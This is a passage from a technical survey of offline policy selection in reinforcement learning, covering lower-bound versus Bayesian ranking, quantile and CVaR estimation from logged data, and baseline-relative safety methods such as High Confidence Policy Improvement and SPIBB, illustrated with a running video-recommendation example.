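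They also prove a regret limit for large logs. It depends on the standard deviation of the best policy's weighted rewards and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a few candidates with highly variable weighted rewards do little harm. The experiment helps show which lower bound to use, but it can't show that lower bounds select better than plain estimates because all three scores were lower bounds.

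### Ranking to suit a stated goal

*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* disputes the usual preference for lower bounds, arguing that any single score per policy will be wrong for some purposes. The running example supports this. Suppose the service believes each policy's value is normally distributed around its estimate, with the standard error as the standard deviation. A then has about a 60% chance of exceeding 11.5 hours, B's estimated value, and a 16% chance of falling below the baseline.

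| Goal | Best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | A | 12.0 hours |
| Greatest chance of being the best candidate | A | About 60% |
| Highest value exceeded with 95% probability | B | 11.01 hours |
| Smallest chance of falling below the baseline | C | Practically zero, as for B |
| Two-policy shortlist with the best expected winner | A and B | 12.6 hours |

The last row assumes that a live test will identify the better of the two policies. Ranking by lower bounds would shortlist B and C, and the better of those two has an expected value of only 11.5 hours. A's uncertainty is an advantage on a shortlist, because the service can drop A if the test goes badly and gains a lot if it goes well.

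To pursue such goals, the service needs a belief about every candidate's value. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* obtains one with BayesDICE, a method that uses a correction ratio $\zeta(s,a)$. This ratio is how often the candidate would visit state $s$ and take action $a$, divided by how often this happens in the log. The average of $\zeta(s,a)\,r$ over the log estimates the candidate's value per step. This estimate does not require multiplying importance weights over a whole episode or knowing the behaviour probabilities.

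The correct ratios must satisfy a consistency condition: the candidate's visits to a state have to match the number of episodes that start there plus the number of arrivals from earlier states. Let $\ell(\zeta, D)$ measure how far a set of ratios violates this condition on the log $D$. BayesDICE starts from a prior distribution $p$ over the ratios and finds the distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \frac{\lambda}{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim q}\left[\ell(\zeta, D)\right].$$

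The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. The second penalises inconsistent ratios, and the constants $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ set the balance between the two terms. Each set of ratios drawn from $q$ gives one possible value for the policy, so repeated draws give a distribution of values. Because this procedure replaces the usual likelihood with a penalty, experiments are needed to check whether its uncertainty is realistic. Across 200 simulated logs in each setting, its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

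A second procedure, OfflineSelect, turns these beliefs into a ranking:

1. State the goal as a score for a ranking, such as the regret of the best policy among the top $k$.
2. Draw a possible value for every candidate from its distribution.
3. Score every possible ordering of the candidates as if those values were true.
4. Repeat the draws many times and choose the ordering with the best average score.

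Five candidates have 120 possible orderings. For larger sets, goals such as top-$k$ regret have enough structure to avoid checking every ordering.

The experiments used two tasks with five candidate policies each. In a two-armed bandit, where each arm pays 0 or 1, the candidates chose the better arm 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of the time. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm has to touch a target, and the candidates added different amounts of noise to a trained policy's movements. With the beliefs held fixed, OfflineSelect did best when it optimised the same score later used to judge the ranking. Ranking by the mean, or by the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, could do much worse. In the 2020 version of the paper, the lower-bound ranking almost always did worse than ranking by the mean or the upper bound. But the differences depended on the goal, and in further Reacher tests the rules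 had similar top-$k$ precision and regret.

These results show that lower-bound ranking can increase regret, but not how often it does. The candidates were few and closely related, and the "lower bound" was only one standard deviation below the mean. The bandit task also resembles the cases where Xiao and colleagues would expect pessimism to fail. In the reported regret comparison with other methods, the behaviour policy chose the better arm 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. The best candidate was therefore the one furthest from the logged data, and a lower bound penalises such candidates most.

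BayesDICE treats the candidates' values as independent, although all the estimates come from the same log, and this can distort a shortlist. Suppose the service adds a near copy of A whose estimate always has the same error as A's. If it treats the two values as independent, the service will calculate an expected value of 13.1 hours for the winner of a shortlist of A and its copy, and will prefer that shortlist to A and B. The correct expected value is 12.0 hours, because testing the copy adds nothing.

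The method that picks the best policy most often may not have the lowest regret. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* tested selection among seven candidates, in some tests with a shared log, and found that model-based estimates picked the best candidate more often, while importance sampling had slightly lower regret. A method can miss the best candidate often and still have low regret if the one it picks instead is usually almost as good.

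Choosing the policy with the best lower bound does not generally minimise average regret. Given a belief about the candidates' values, the expected regret of choosing $\pi$ is the expected value of the best candidate minus the expected value of $\pi$. The choice affects only the second term, so the policy with the highest expected value minimises expected regret, and adding a penalty for uncertainty cannot reduce it. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) constructs problems in which the lower-bound rule's extra regret grows without limit as the uncertainty about one action increases.

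The expected value in this argument includes any prior knowledge, so it can differ from the raw estimate. If the service has no prior view of how good the candidates are, A's expected value is 12.0 hours, and choosing B gives up half an hour on average. The earlier prior pulled A's expected value below B's, so under that prior minimising expected regret selects B, as the lower bound does.

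## Lower quantiles and tail averages of returns

Every rule so far ranks policies by average return, using either the estimate or a cautious version of it. A policy can rank first under all of them and still give a sizeable minority of subscribers a very poor month. A lower quantile of returns measures that risk directly. It is the return that a chosen small share of episodes, such as 10%, fall at or below.

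In the running example, 15% of months under policy A bring only 3.5 hours of viewing, so A's 10% quantile is 3.5 hours. Under B, 20% of months bring only 1.5 hours, so its 10% quantile is 1.5 hours. C's is 10 hours. A has the highest estimate, B has the highest lower confidence bound, and C has the highest 10% quantile, so the three criteria select different policies.

### Uncertainty about the average and spread between episodes

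Lower confidence bounds and lower quantiles are easy to confuse because both come with a percentage. The 95% in a confidence bound is a proportion of the sets of logs the service might have collected, while the 10% in a quantile is a proportion of episodes under the policy. The 10% would mean the same thing even if the service knew the policy's behaviour perfectly.

More data affects the lower bounds and the quantiles differently. If the service's log were a hundred times as large and the estimates stayed the same, the standard errors would shrink tenfold. The 95% lower bounds would rise to 11.67 for A, 11.45 for B and 10.79 for C, ranking the policies in the same order as the estimates. The 10% quantiles would still be 3.5, 1.5 and 10.

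The right measure of a policy's returns depends on whether good episodes make up for bad ones. If the service's only goal is total viewing, they do, and the average is the right target. But a patient harmed by a treatment policy gains nothing from other patients' recoveries. Kiyohara and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which must avoid catastrophic accidents even when their probability is below 0.1%. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) recommends measures of the worst outcomes for automated healthcare, but medians and other quantiles for online recommendations, where noisy data can distort an average.

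### Quantiles and tail averages

Let $G$ be the return of one episode under policy $\pi$, and let $F_\pi(x) = \Pr(G \le x)$ be its cumulative distribution function, the share of episodes with a return of at most $x$. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is

$$q_\alpha(\pi) = \min\{x : F_\pi(x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

In finance this is the value at risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes:

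$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(\pi)\,du.$$

Papers that measure costs instead of returns use the upper tail, and some write the average over the worst 10% as CVaR at level 0.9.

| Policy | Estimated value | 95% lower bound | 10% quantile | 25% quantile | 25% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |
| A | 12.0 | 8.71 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
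| B | 11.5 | 11.01 | 1.5 | 14 | 4.0 |
| C | 10.8 | 10.72 | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

The worst quarter of A's months consists of the 15% with 3.5 hours and another 10% with 13.5 hours, so A's 25% CVaR, the average over those months, is $(0.15 \times 3.5 + 0.10 \times 13.5)/0.25 = 7.5$ hours.

The choice of level can decide the ranking. C has the highest quantile at the 10% level, A at 18% and B at 25%, because a policy's bad months no longer affect its quantile once the level exceeds the fraction of months that are bad. CVaR changes gradually with the level, and C ranks first by CVaR at every level up to about 43%.

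### Estimating the distribution from a log

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight, which corrects the average but not the distribution. Suppose two logged months each have a return of 4 hours, and their weights are 0 and 3. The weighted returns are 0 and 12 hours, and the candidate policy would produce neither. Sorting the weighted returns therefore doesn't give the candidate's quantiles.

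Chandak and colleagues weight the counting of episodes instead. The share of episodes at or below $x$ is the average of a variable that equals 1 when $G \le x$ and 0 otherwise, so importance sampling can estimate it like any other average:

$$\hat F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w^{(i)}_{0:T-1}\,\mathbb{1}\{G_i \le x\}.$$

With correct behaviour probabilities and full coverage, $\hat F(x)$ is unbiased at every $x$. A quantile or CVaR computed from $\hat F$ is usually biased in finite samples, because neither is a linear function of $\hat F$.

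Suppose the log has ten months, four of which have weight 0 under the candidate. The table sorts the other six by return.

| Return (hours) | Weight | $\hat F$ | $\hat F$ capped at 1 | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 14 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

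The weights add up to 12.5 instead of 10, so $\hat F$ rises above 1, which is impossible for a share. The usual correction caps it at 1. The self-normalised version divides by 12.5 instead of 10, so it ends at exactly 1.

The 10% quantile is the number of hours in the first row where a version's column reaches at least 0.10, which is 5 hours for every version. The 30% quantile is 8 hours for the capped version and 10 for the self-normalised one. In the capped version, the lowest 10% of months consists of 5% at 2 hours and 5% at 5 hours, so the 10% CVaR is 3.5 hours. In the self-normalised version, it is $(0.04 \times 2 + 0.06 \times 5)/0.10 = 3.8$ hours.

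Chandak and colleagues' CVaR formula counts the whole 0.10 step at 5 hours, although only half of it belongs to the worst 10%. The formula gives $(0.05 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 5)/0.10 = 6.0$, which is higher than the 5-hour quantile and so cannot be the average of returns at or below it. The discrepancy vanishes in large logs where no single return carries much weight.

Errors in the weights build up from the lowest return to the highest, so $\hat F$ is usually most precise at low returns. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also considers the complement, which adds up the weights of episodes with returns above $x$ and subtracts the total from 1. The complement is most precise at high returns. In the example, it gives $1 - 1.1 = -0.1$ at 5 hours, and its 10% quantile is 8 hours. The paper proposes using whichever version has the lower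 sample variance at each $x$. One sentence in the paper recommends the complement for low returns, but its variance formula gives $\hat F$ the lower variance there. The complement did better on CVaR in one of the paper's experiments because the outcomes were costs, for which the bad tail is the upper one.

Bias also matters when the log is missing its largest weights. The total weight is then too small, so $\hat F$ is too low and the estimated quantile is too high. If half the weight is missing evenly across returns, the estimated 10% quantile is really the 20% quantile. Averages of non-negative returns err low in such logs, which is safer. Quantiles estimated from the complement also err low, so the complement may be the better choice despite its noise. Self-normalising corrects the total weight, but the estimate still depends on the few episodes that have weight.

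### Fitted and doubly robust distributions

A fitted model can reduce the noise, as it does for averages. For one-step decisions, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, use a model $\hat H(x; s, a)$ of the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ earns at most $x$. Their doubly robust estimate is

$$\hat F_{\text{DR}}(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s_i)\hat H(x; s_i,a) + w_i\left(\mathbb{1}\{r_i\le x\} - \hat H(x; s_i,a_i)\right)\right].$$

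The subtraction can make the estimate negative or cause it to fall as $x$ rises. The correction replaces each value with the highest value so far and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For example, the values 0.04, −0.02, 0.10, 0.08, 1.03 become 0.04, 0.04, 0.10, 0.10, 1. The correction doesn't change the 10% quantile, because the estimate still first reaches 0.10 at the same return.

For longer episodes, the 2022 paper works backwards from the last step. The return from step $t$ onwards is at most $x$ exactly when the return from the next step is at most $(x - r_t)/\gamma$. With $\rho_t$ as the ratio at step $t$, and $\bar F$ as the model's distribution of future returns, the recursion is

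$$\hat F_t(x) = \bar F(x\mid s_t) + \rho_t\left[\hat F_{t+1}\!\left(\frac{x-r_t}{\gamma}\right) - \bar F(x\mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

After the last step, $\hat F_T(x)$ is 1 for $x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. Kiyohara and colleagues implement a simpler version in SCOPE-RL. This version subtracts a prediction only for the first state and action and multiplies the difference by the weight of the whole episode, so it can't reduce variance step by step.

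Huang and colleagues tested the recursive method on a grid task with a cliff and on a diabetes simulator, both with 200-step episodes. The method estimated the distribution, the average and the 25% CVaR more accurately than importance sampling did. The fitted model alone was sometimes the most accurate when there was very little logged data, but it estimated the upper tail poorly. A model that fits typical outcomes well can therefore be wrong about the outcomes that a safety criterion depends on.

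The one-step experiments in the 2021 paper show that the doubly robust estimator's advantage over importance sampling depends heavily on the model. On the PageBlocks classification data, the doubly robust estimator needed about a tenth as much data to reach the same accuracy. On OptDigits, where the model was poor at first, it did worse than importance sampling with small logs and better with large ones. These tests measured CVaR as the average over the worse half of outcomes, so they provide little evidence about rare outcomes.

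Fitted Q evaluation also has a distributional version. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train a neural network $f(s,a,\tau)$ to output the quantile at any level $\tau$. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. For every logged step, draw the next action $a'$ from the candidate and a random level $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the target $y = r + \gamma f_{k-1}(s',a',u)$. The random level makes the second term a random draw from the previous round's distribution of future returns.
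3. Draw another random level $\tau$ and fit $f_k(s,a,\tau)$ to the targets with a lopsided penalty, which charges $\tau$ per unit for predicting too low and $1-\tau$ for predicting too high.

At $\tau = 0.1$, the quantile loss penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, so the best prediction has 10% of the targets below it.

Kuang and colleagues prove that estimating the whole distribution this way requires the same sample size as estimating the average alone with standard methods. Their measure of error combines the errors in all quantiles, so a large error in the tail may barely affect it. For example, an estimate that is 5 hours too high across the lowest 5% of the distribution and correct elsewhere has an average error of only 0.25 hours. In their experiments, they emphasise that the method estimates the average more accurately. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation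 for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how precision varies between quantiles and argues for lowering them by different amounts instead of applying one penalty to all of them.

### Confidence bands

A quantile estimated from a log is uncertain too. Chandak and colleagues account for this with a confidence band, a pair of curves that $F_\pi$ lies entirely between with probability at least $1-\delta$. They choose several returns and compute a confidence interval for the share of episodes at or below each one, dividing $\delta$ among the intervals. Each share is estimated as an average of weighted zeros and ones, so they can use the truncated bound from *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. Between the chosen returns, they rely on the fact that a distribution function never decreases, so the share at or below 7 hours can't exceed the share at or below 8.

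The lower bound on a quantile comes from the worst distribution inside the band. Suppose a 95% band shows that at most 6% of months have 5 hours or less and at most 14% have 8 hours or less. In the worst case, 6% of months have 0 hours and another 8% have just over 5. The 10% quantile is then at least 5 hours, and the 10% CVaR is at least $(0.06 \times 0 + 0.04 \times 5)/0.10 = 2$ hours. These bounds account for both an unlucky log, through the 95% confidence level, and bad months under the policy, through the 10% level.

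All bounds from one band hold simultaneously, so the service can examine many quantiles of one policy without further correction. Comparing several candidates still requires dividing the error probability among them. The CVaR bound also depends on the worst possible return. If a month in which a subscriber cancels could count as −20 hours, the bound in the example falls from 2 to −10.

Huang and colleagues provide a simpler guarantee for one-step decisions. If the estimated distribution is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ at every point, and rewards lie between 0 and $D$, then the CVaR is wrong by at most $\epsilon D/\alpha$. Consider the earlier log of 1,000 evenings, in which a fair coin chose between two titles and nobody could watch for more than an hour. Their formula gives $\epsilon = 0.30$ at 95% confidence, so the 10% CVaR is known only to within 3 hours, which is useless because it must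 lie between 0 and 1 hour. Getting within 0.1 hours would take about 700,000 evenings, compared with 7,700 for the average by the same method. The 2022 paper shows that, in large samples, no estimator can avoid the factor of $1/\alpha$ in the worst case.

Quantiles have no such guarantee, because a small error in the distribution can change them a lot. If 9% of A's months were bad instead of 15%, its 10% quantile would jump from 3.5 hours to 13.5, while its 10% CVaR would rise only to 4.5. A band still gives a valid interval for a quantile, but Huang and colleagues leave open how quickly that interval shrinks as the log grows.

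In Chandak and colleagues' experiments on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a navigation task, bounds on variance and CVaR needed more data to tighten than bounds on the median. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter but were not guaranteed to hold. Bands that ignored changes in users' interests failed to contain the future distribution when those interests changed quickly.

If the service can limit how far the distribution might move after deployment, it can widen the band by that amount, but this weakens the bounds on low quantiles considerably. For example, if the share of episodes below any return may rise by 10 percentage points, the lower bound on the 10% quantile falls to the lowest possible return, whatever the log contains.

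### Ranking by "lower quartile" in SCOPE-RL

To rank by a quantile, the service estimates it for every candidate and chooses

$$\hat\pi_q = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\hat q_\alpha(\pi).$$

SCOPE-RL has separate functions for ranking by policy value, by its lower bound, by CVaR and by "lower quartile". A lower quartile is normally the 25% quantile, but in this library the user sets the level. The default for reporting true quartiles is 5%, and SCOPE-RL's *Example Codes for Off-Policy Selection* sets it to 30%. In the running example, ranking at the 5% level selects C, while ranking at 25% or 30% selects B, so anyone reporting such a ranking should state the level.

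Kiyohara and colleagues define the lower quantile as $\min\{G \mid F(G)\le\alpha\}$, with the inequality reversed. Taken literally, this gives the lowest return on the scale, since every sufficiently low return satisfies the condition. The standard definition has $F(G)\ge\alpha$, as in Chandak and colleagues' paper. The printed formula for CVaR also omits the division by $\alpha$, although the text correctly describes CVaR as an average. At a fixed $\alpha$, this omission multiplies every candidate's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. These errors in the paper's notation are not evidence that the software makes the same mistakes.

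The ranking uses point estimates, so the optimiser's curse also applies, often more strongly than when ranking by averages. Suppose ten candidates have the same normal distribution of returns, with a mean of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 4, and the log provides as much information as 100 independent episodes of each. The standard error is 0.4 hours for the average but about 0.85 for the 5% quantile. If the errors are independent, the highest estimated average is about 0.6 hours too high, and the highest estimated quantile about 1.3.

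The service can instead choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its quantile. The earlier regret argument still works with quantiles in place of averages, provided the bounds hold for all candidates at once. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) combines the two kinds of caution for learning policies in one-step problems, and notes that risk-aware learning from logs has been studied far less than risk-aware learning online.

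### Cases where the criterion misleads

A quantile does not depend on how low the returns below it are. Suppose a new policy D gives 12 hours in 95% of months, but in the other 5% the subscriber cancels without watching anything. Its 10% quantile is 12 hours, so it ranks above C. If the service counts each cancellation as −20 hours, D's 10% quantile is still 12. Its 10% CVaR is 6 hours in the first case and −4 in the second, so by CVaR it ranks well below C in both. The 5% quantile would reflect D's cancellations, but not those of a policy with a 4% cancellation risk.

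CVaR can reflect a disaster only if the estimated return distribution includes it, and a small sample may contain no disasters. If the service ran the candidate itself, it would need 29 episodes to have a 95% chance of observing at least one return from the worst 10%. It would need 59 episodes for the worst 5%, 299 for the worst 1% and about 3,000 for the worst 0.1%. An off-policy log needs an effective sample size of roughly the same order, which can require far more logged episodes.

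The log gives an effective sample of only about three episodes for policy A, and three episodes would include none of A's bad months 61% of the time. A's estimated 10% quantile of 3.5 hours is therefore little better than a guess, and no useful 95% lower bound is possible. B's estimate is lower but much more reliable, because its effective sample is about 280 episodes. Ranking by point estimates of the quantile gives the order C, A, B, but ranking by lower bounds would put A last. Point estimates tend to favour candidates with poor coverage, because those candidates' bad episodes are the most likely to be missing from the log.

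Quantile ranking can also favour an overly cautious policy. One that produced exactly 10.1 hours every month would rank above C, although its average is 0.7 hours lower. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (2025) suggests choosing the option with the smallest tail risk among those with an acceptable average. Another solution is to score each policy by a weighted mixture of its average and its CVaR. With the 10% CVaR in the running example, C scores highest unless the average receives more than 84% of the weight, in which case A does.

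*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) used mixtures of this kind to train investment policies on logged data. In a later, held-out period, these policies had better 20% CVaRs than a policy trained for average return, and one of them had both the highest CVaR and the highest ratio of return to risk. This suggests that risk preferences chosen offline can carry over to new data, although the test covered only one course of market events.

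Low returns may also have little to do with the policy. If 12% of subscribers watch nothing, regardless of what the service recommends, every candidate policy has a 10% quantile and a 10% CVaR of zero, so all the candidates tie on both measures. The service could exclude inactive subscribers in advance, or compare quantiles within groups of similar subscribers, though each group would then have less data.

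### Tails beyond the data

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate outcomes too rare to appear often in the data. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) sets a high threshold for costs and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which costs exceed it. Generalised Pareto distributions approximate the tails of many distributions, so the fit can be used to estimate CVaR at more extreme levels. In simulations that included hedging financial options, the method could outperform estimates from the observed distribution, which were quite poor when the tail contained few observations.

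Ordinary test data may not reveal such an advantage. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) compared a hedging policy trained with extreme value theory to one trained on the observed CVaR. On 100,000 ordinary simulated market paths, the two had nearly identical average errors and similar tails. On 3,000 paths chosen for extreme market movements, the policy trained with extreme value theory had smaller errors across much of the distribution. A service with only a historical log cannot generate additional extreme episodes in this way.

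The choice between tail measures may matter less at sufficiently extreme levels. *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* shows that, when losses are heavy-tailed, ranking options by quantile, CVaR or the probability of a large loss eventually gives the same order as ranking them by how slowly the tail decays. Its method collects new samples, whereas *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data* (2025) addresses observational data. The latter proposes a measure of how much a treatment changes extreme outcomes, and identifies the main difficulty as inferring the shape of the tail from a finite sample. Extrapolation replaces missing data with an assumption about that shape. If a policy causes a kind of failure that is absent from the log, a curve fitted to milder failures may not predict it.

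### Worst cases judged by agreement with an expert

In *Probabilistic Offline Policy Ranking with Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Da, Jenkins and colleagues rank policies by their worst cases without using rewards or behaviour probabilities. Their method needs a record of an expert's decisions and scores each candidate by $\theta$, the probability that the candidate acts as the expert would.

The method repeatedly draws five expert episodes at random, determines what the candidate policy would have done in the same states, and measures how similar its actions are to the expert's. The average and variance of the five similarity scores determine which values of $\theta$ are plausible. A sampling algorithm then produces 500 values that approximate a posterior distribution for $\theta$. Their average ranks policies by typical performance, and the lowest 5% of the values, about 25 draws, rank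 them by worst case.

This lower tail describes uncertainty about how closely a policy agrees with the expert. It is not a confidence bound on average return or a quantile of returns. Da and colleagues nevertheless tested it against actual returns, using publicly available policies with similar average returns on the mountain car task. They ran each policy 10,000 times and took the average of its lowest 5% of returns as its true worst case. Their method ranked the policies' worst cases more accurately than fitted Q evaluation, BayesDICE and the other methods they compared.

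The comparison favours Da and colleagues' method, because most of the alternatives estimate only average return and none uses an estimated return distribution. They left out importance sampling because their data lacked behaviour probabilities. Much of the method's accuracy may come from the expert data. In separate tests of ranking by average return, measuring only agreement with the expert gave rank correlations of 0.94, 0.995 and 0.82 on three control tasks. The full method scored 0.97, 1.00 and 0.90, and BayesDICE scored 0.26, 0.86 and 0.30.

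Agreement with an expert is a useful safety measure only if the expert is good and deviating from the expert's choices is harmful. A candidate that improves on the expert by acting differently would score low. One that matches the expert in 99% of states but makes a fatal choice in the rest could score high, even though its worst returns would be very low.

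## Safety relative to a baseline policy

The criteria above rank candidates against one another, so they always produce a winner, even when every candidate is worse than the policy now in use. A safety criterion sets a minimum standard, usually relative to the baseline policy, and allows the service to deploy nothing new if none of the candidates meets it. This comparison matters in practice because, as Simão (2023) notes in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it is hard to persuade the people responsible for a system to adopt a learned policy that might perform considerably worse than the policy that produced the data.

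### Four ways to state the criterion

Write $\pi_0$ for the baseline policy.

| Criterion | Condition | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | $J(\pi) \ge c$ | At least 9.5 hours, if the service needs that much viewing to cover its costs |
| Share of the baseline's value | $J(\pi) \ge \kappa J(\pi_0)$ | At least 9 hours, for $\kappa = 0.9$ |
| Difference from the baseline's value | $J(\pi) - J(\pi_0) \ge -m$ | At least 10 hours for $m = 0$, or 9 hours for $m = 1$ |
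| High-probability version of any of these | The procedure deploys a policy that violates the condition in at most a share $\delta$ of logs | The policy's 95% lower bound must reach the threshold |

A fixed threshold suits cases with an outside standard, such as a legal limit or a break-even point, but a policy can meet it and still be no better than the one it replaces. The other two conditions compare the two policies directly. SCOPE-RL supports both a fixed threshold and one set as a share of the behaviour policy's value, so a share of 0.9 means a candidate must exceed 90% of that value.

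A 10% loss can be larger than it sounds. In the library's bidding example, the behaviour policy's value is 14.76, so the threshold is 13.28. Random bidding is worth about 12.7, or 86% of the behaviour policy's value, so it only narrowly fails the 90% rule. The permitted loss of 1.5 is more than half of the difference in value between the behaviour policy and random bidding.

The probability in the last row of the table covers all logs, including those in which the procedure deploys nothing new. If every candidate is worse than the baseline and a test approves one in 4% of logs, the procedure meets a 5% limit even though every policy it approves is unsafe. Meeting the limit therefore doesn't mean that 95% of approved policies are safe.

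### The 90% rule and the position of zero

Under the 90% rule, the video service's threshold is 9 hours. The estimates for A (12.0), B (11.5) and C (10.8) all pass. If the service uses 95% lower bounds instead, B (11.01) and C (10.72) still pass, but A (8.71) fails. Correcting the bounds for three candidates doesn't change these results. The rule doesn't choose between B and C, so the service might then deploy B, which has the higher estimate.

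A threshold set as a percentage of the baseline's value makes sense only if zero has a natural meaning. Suppose the service subtracts 20 from every return, perhaps to account for a fixed cost per subscriber-month. The differences between policies stay the same, but the baseline's value becomes −10 and the threshold becomes $0.9 \times (-10) = -9$. The baseline now falls below the threshold, and so does C at −9.2, although C is still 0.8 hours better than the baseline.

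In general, subtracting $d$ from every return changes the condition to $J(\pi) - d \ge \kappa\,(J(\pi_0) - d)$, which in the original hours means

$$J(\pi) \ge \kappa J(\pi_0) + (1-\kappa)\,d.$$

With $\kappa = 0.9$ and $d = 20$, the threshold rises from 9 hours to 11. Adding 90 to every return ($d = -90$) lowers the threshold to 0 hours, so a policy under which nobody watches anything would pass.

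Such shifts are common in reinforcement learning. Thomas and colleagues use a grid task in which every step earns −1, and they rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 using assumed lower and upper limits. The rescaled value therefore depends partly on the lower limit the analyst picked.

The difference rule avoids the problem because $d$ cancels. With a permitted loss of 1 hour, C passes both before and after the subtraction. However, the permitted loss has a unit, so the service has to decide how many hours of loss to accept. A share needs no unit, which is convenient when one rule has to cover several outcomes. Using a share is also harmless for quantities such as the number of messages sent, where zero means none.

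### High Confidence Policy Improvement

Thomas and colleagues' method guarantees a fixed threshold $c$ with high probability. The user picks $c$ and $\delta$, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest, $m$ episodes, in a test set.
2. For each policy $\pi$ under consideration, use the training set to predict the lower bound $\tilde L(\pi)$ that the test set will give. With Student's $t$, the average and the spread come from the training set but the sample size from the test set.
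3. If $\tilde L(\pi) \ge c$, score the policy by its self-normalised importance sampling estimate. Otherwise score it by $\tilde L(\pi)$. The policy with the highest score becomes the candidate.
4. Compute the candidate's actual lower bound on the test set. If it is at least $c$, return the candidate.
5. If it is lower, return "No Solution Found".

The scoring rule in step 3 selects the best policy among those likely to pass, or the one closest to passing if none is likely to. Suppose the video service sets $c = 10$ and the training fifth gives the same estimates and spreads as the full log. The predicted bounds are 8.3 for A, 10.9 for B and 10.7 for C. Only A's bound is below 10, so A scores 8.3, while B and C score their estimates of 11.5 and 10.8. B has the highest score and goes to the test. If B fails, the service doesn't test C, because a second test would add another chance of error.

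With few training episodes, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails. Thomas and colleagues counter this by searching only among mixtures of a new policy with the initial one:

$$\mu(a \mid s) = \alpha\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a \mid s).$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. Cross-validation on the training set determines $\alpha$. Mixing also reduces the variance of the importance weights. In the earlier case of a fixed rule judged from thirty coin tosses, the weight has a variance of more than a billion. Mixing the rule half and half with the coin toss reduces the variance to about 800, and giving the rule a 10% share reduces it to 0.35.

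Thomas and colleagues set $\delta$ to 5% and $c$ to an estimate of the initial policy's value. On the mountain car task, the version based on the truncated bound never changed the policy with 50 episodes. It could find an improvement with 900, or with 400 when it searched among mixtures. All versions found an optimal policy with 5,000. The bootstrap version needed as few as 50 episodes, but its guarantee is only approximate.

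Repeating the procedure and collecting new data with the best approved policy worked better than using one large batch. With 200 episodes in total, the $t$ and bootstrap versions reached a rescaled return of about 0.6 in one batch and 0.7 to 0.86 when repeated. The repeated version approved a worse policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on mountain car, and never on the grid task or on a digital marketing task built from a large company's data. These low rates are only mild evidence of safety, because the initial policies left plenty of room for improvement, so the search probably had few opportunities to approve a worse one.

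### Staying near the baseline where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, builds caution into the policy itself. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling. The method counts how often the log contains each action in each state. Where the count is below a chosen minimum, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the minimum.

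For example, suppose that in one state the baseline shows title X on 60% of evenings, Y on 39% and Z on 1%. The log has 1,000 such evenings, with average viewing of 0.4 hours for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.9 for Z. A policy chosen to maximize these averages would always show Z, whose average comes from only ten evenings. With a minimum count of 50, SPIBB keeps Z at 1% and shows Y on the other 99%. Its estimated gain over the baseline is $0.6 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.12$ hours. The unreliable average for Z does not affect this gain, because both policies show Z equally often.

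High Confidence Policy Improvement can reject its candidate and return nothing, while SPIBB always returns a policy, which may be the baseline itself. SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy's value is at most a small margin below the baseline's, and this margin shrinks as the minimum count grows. A higher minimum therefore makes the policy safer but leaves fewer actions open to change. SPIBB constructs a policy instead of choosing from a list, but a service could add that policy to its candidates and test it with the others.

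The original method counts each state separately, so it needs a lot of data when there are many states. Simão extends the approach to problems where each part of the state depends on only a few others. Data about one state then also applies to others, and the resulting algorithms need orders of magnitude less data. Simão also proves guarantees for cases where the analyst must estimate the behaviour policy because people made the logged decisions, as in crop management or pharmaceutical tests.

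### Estimating the difference directly

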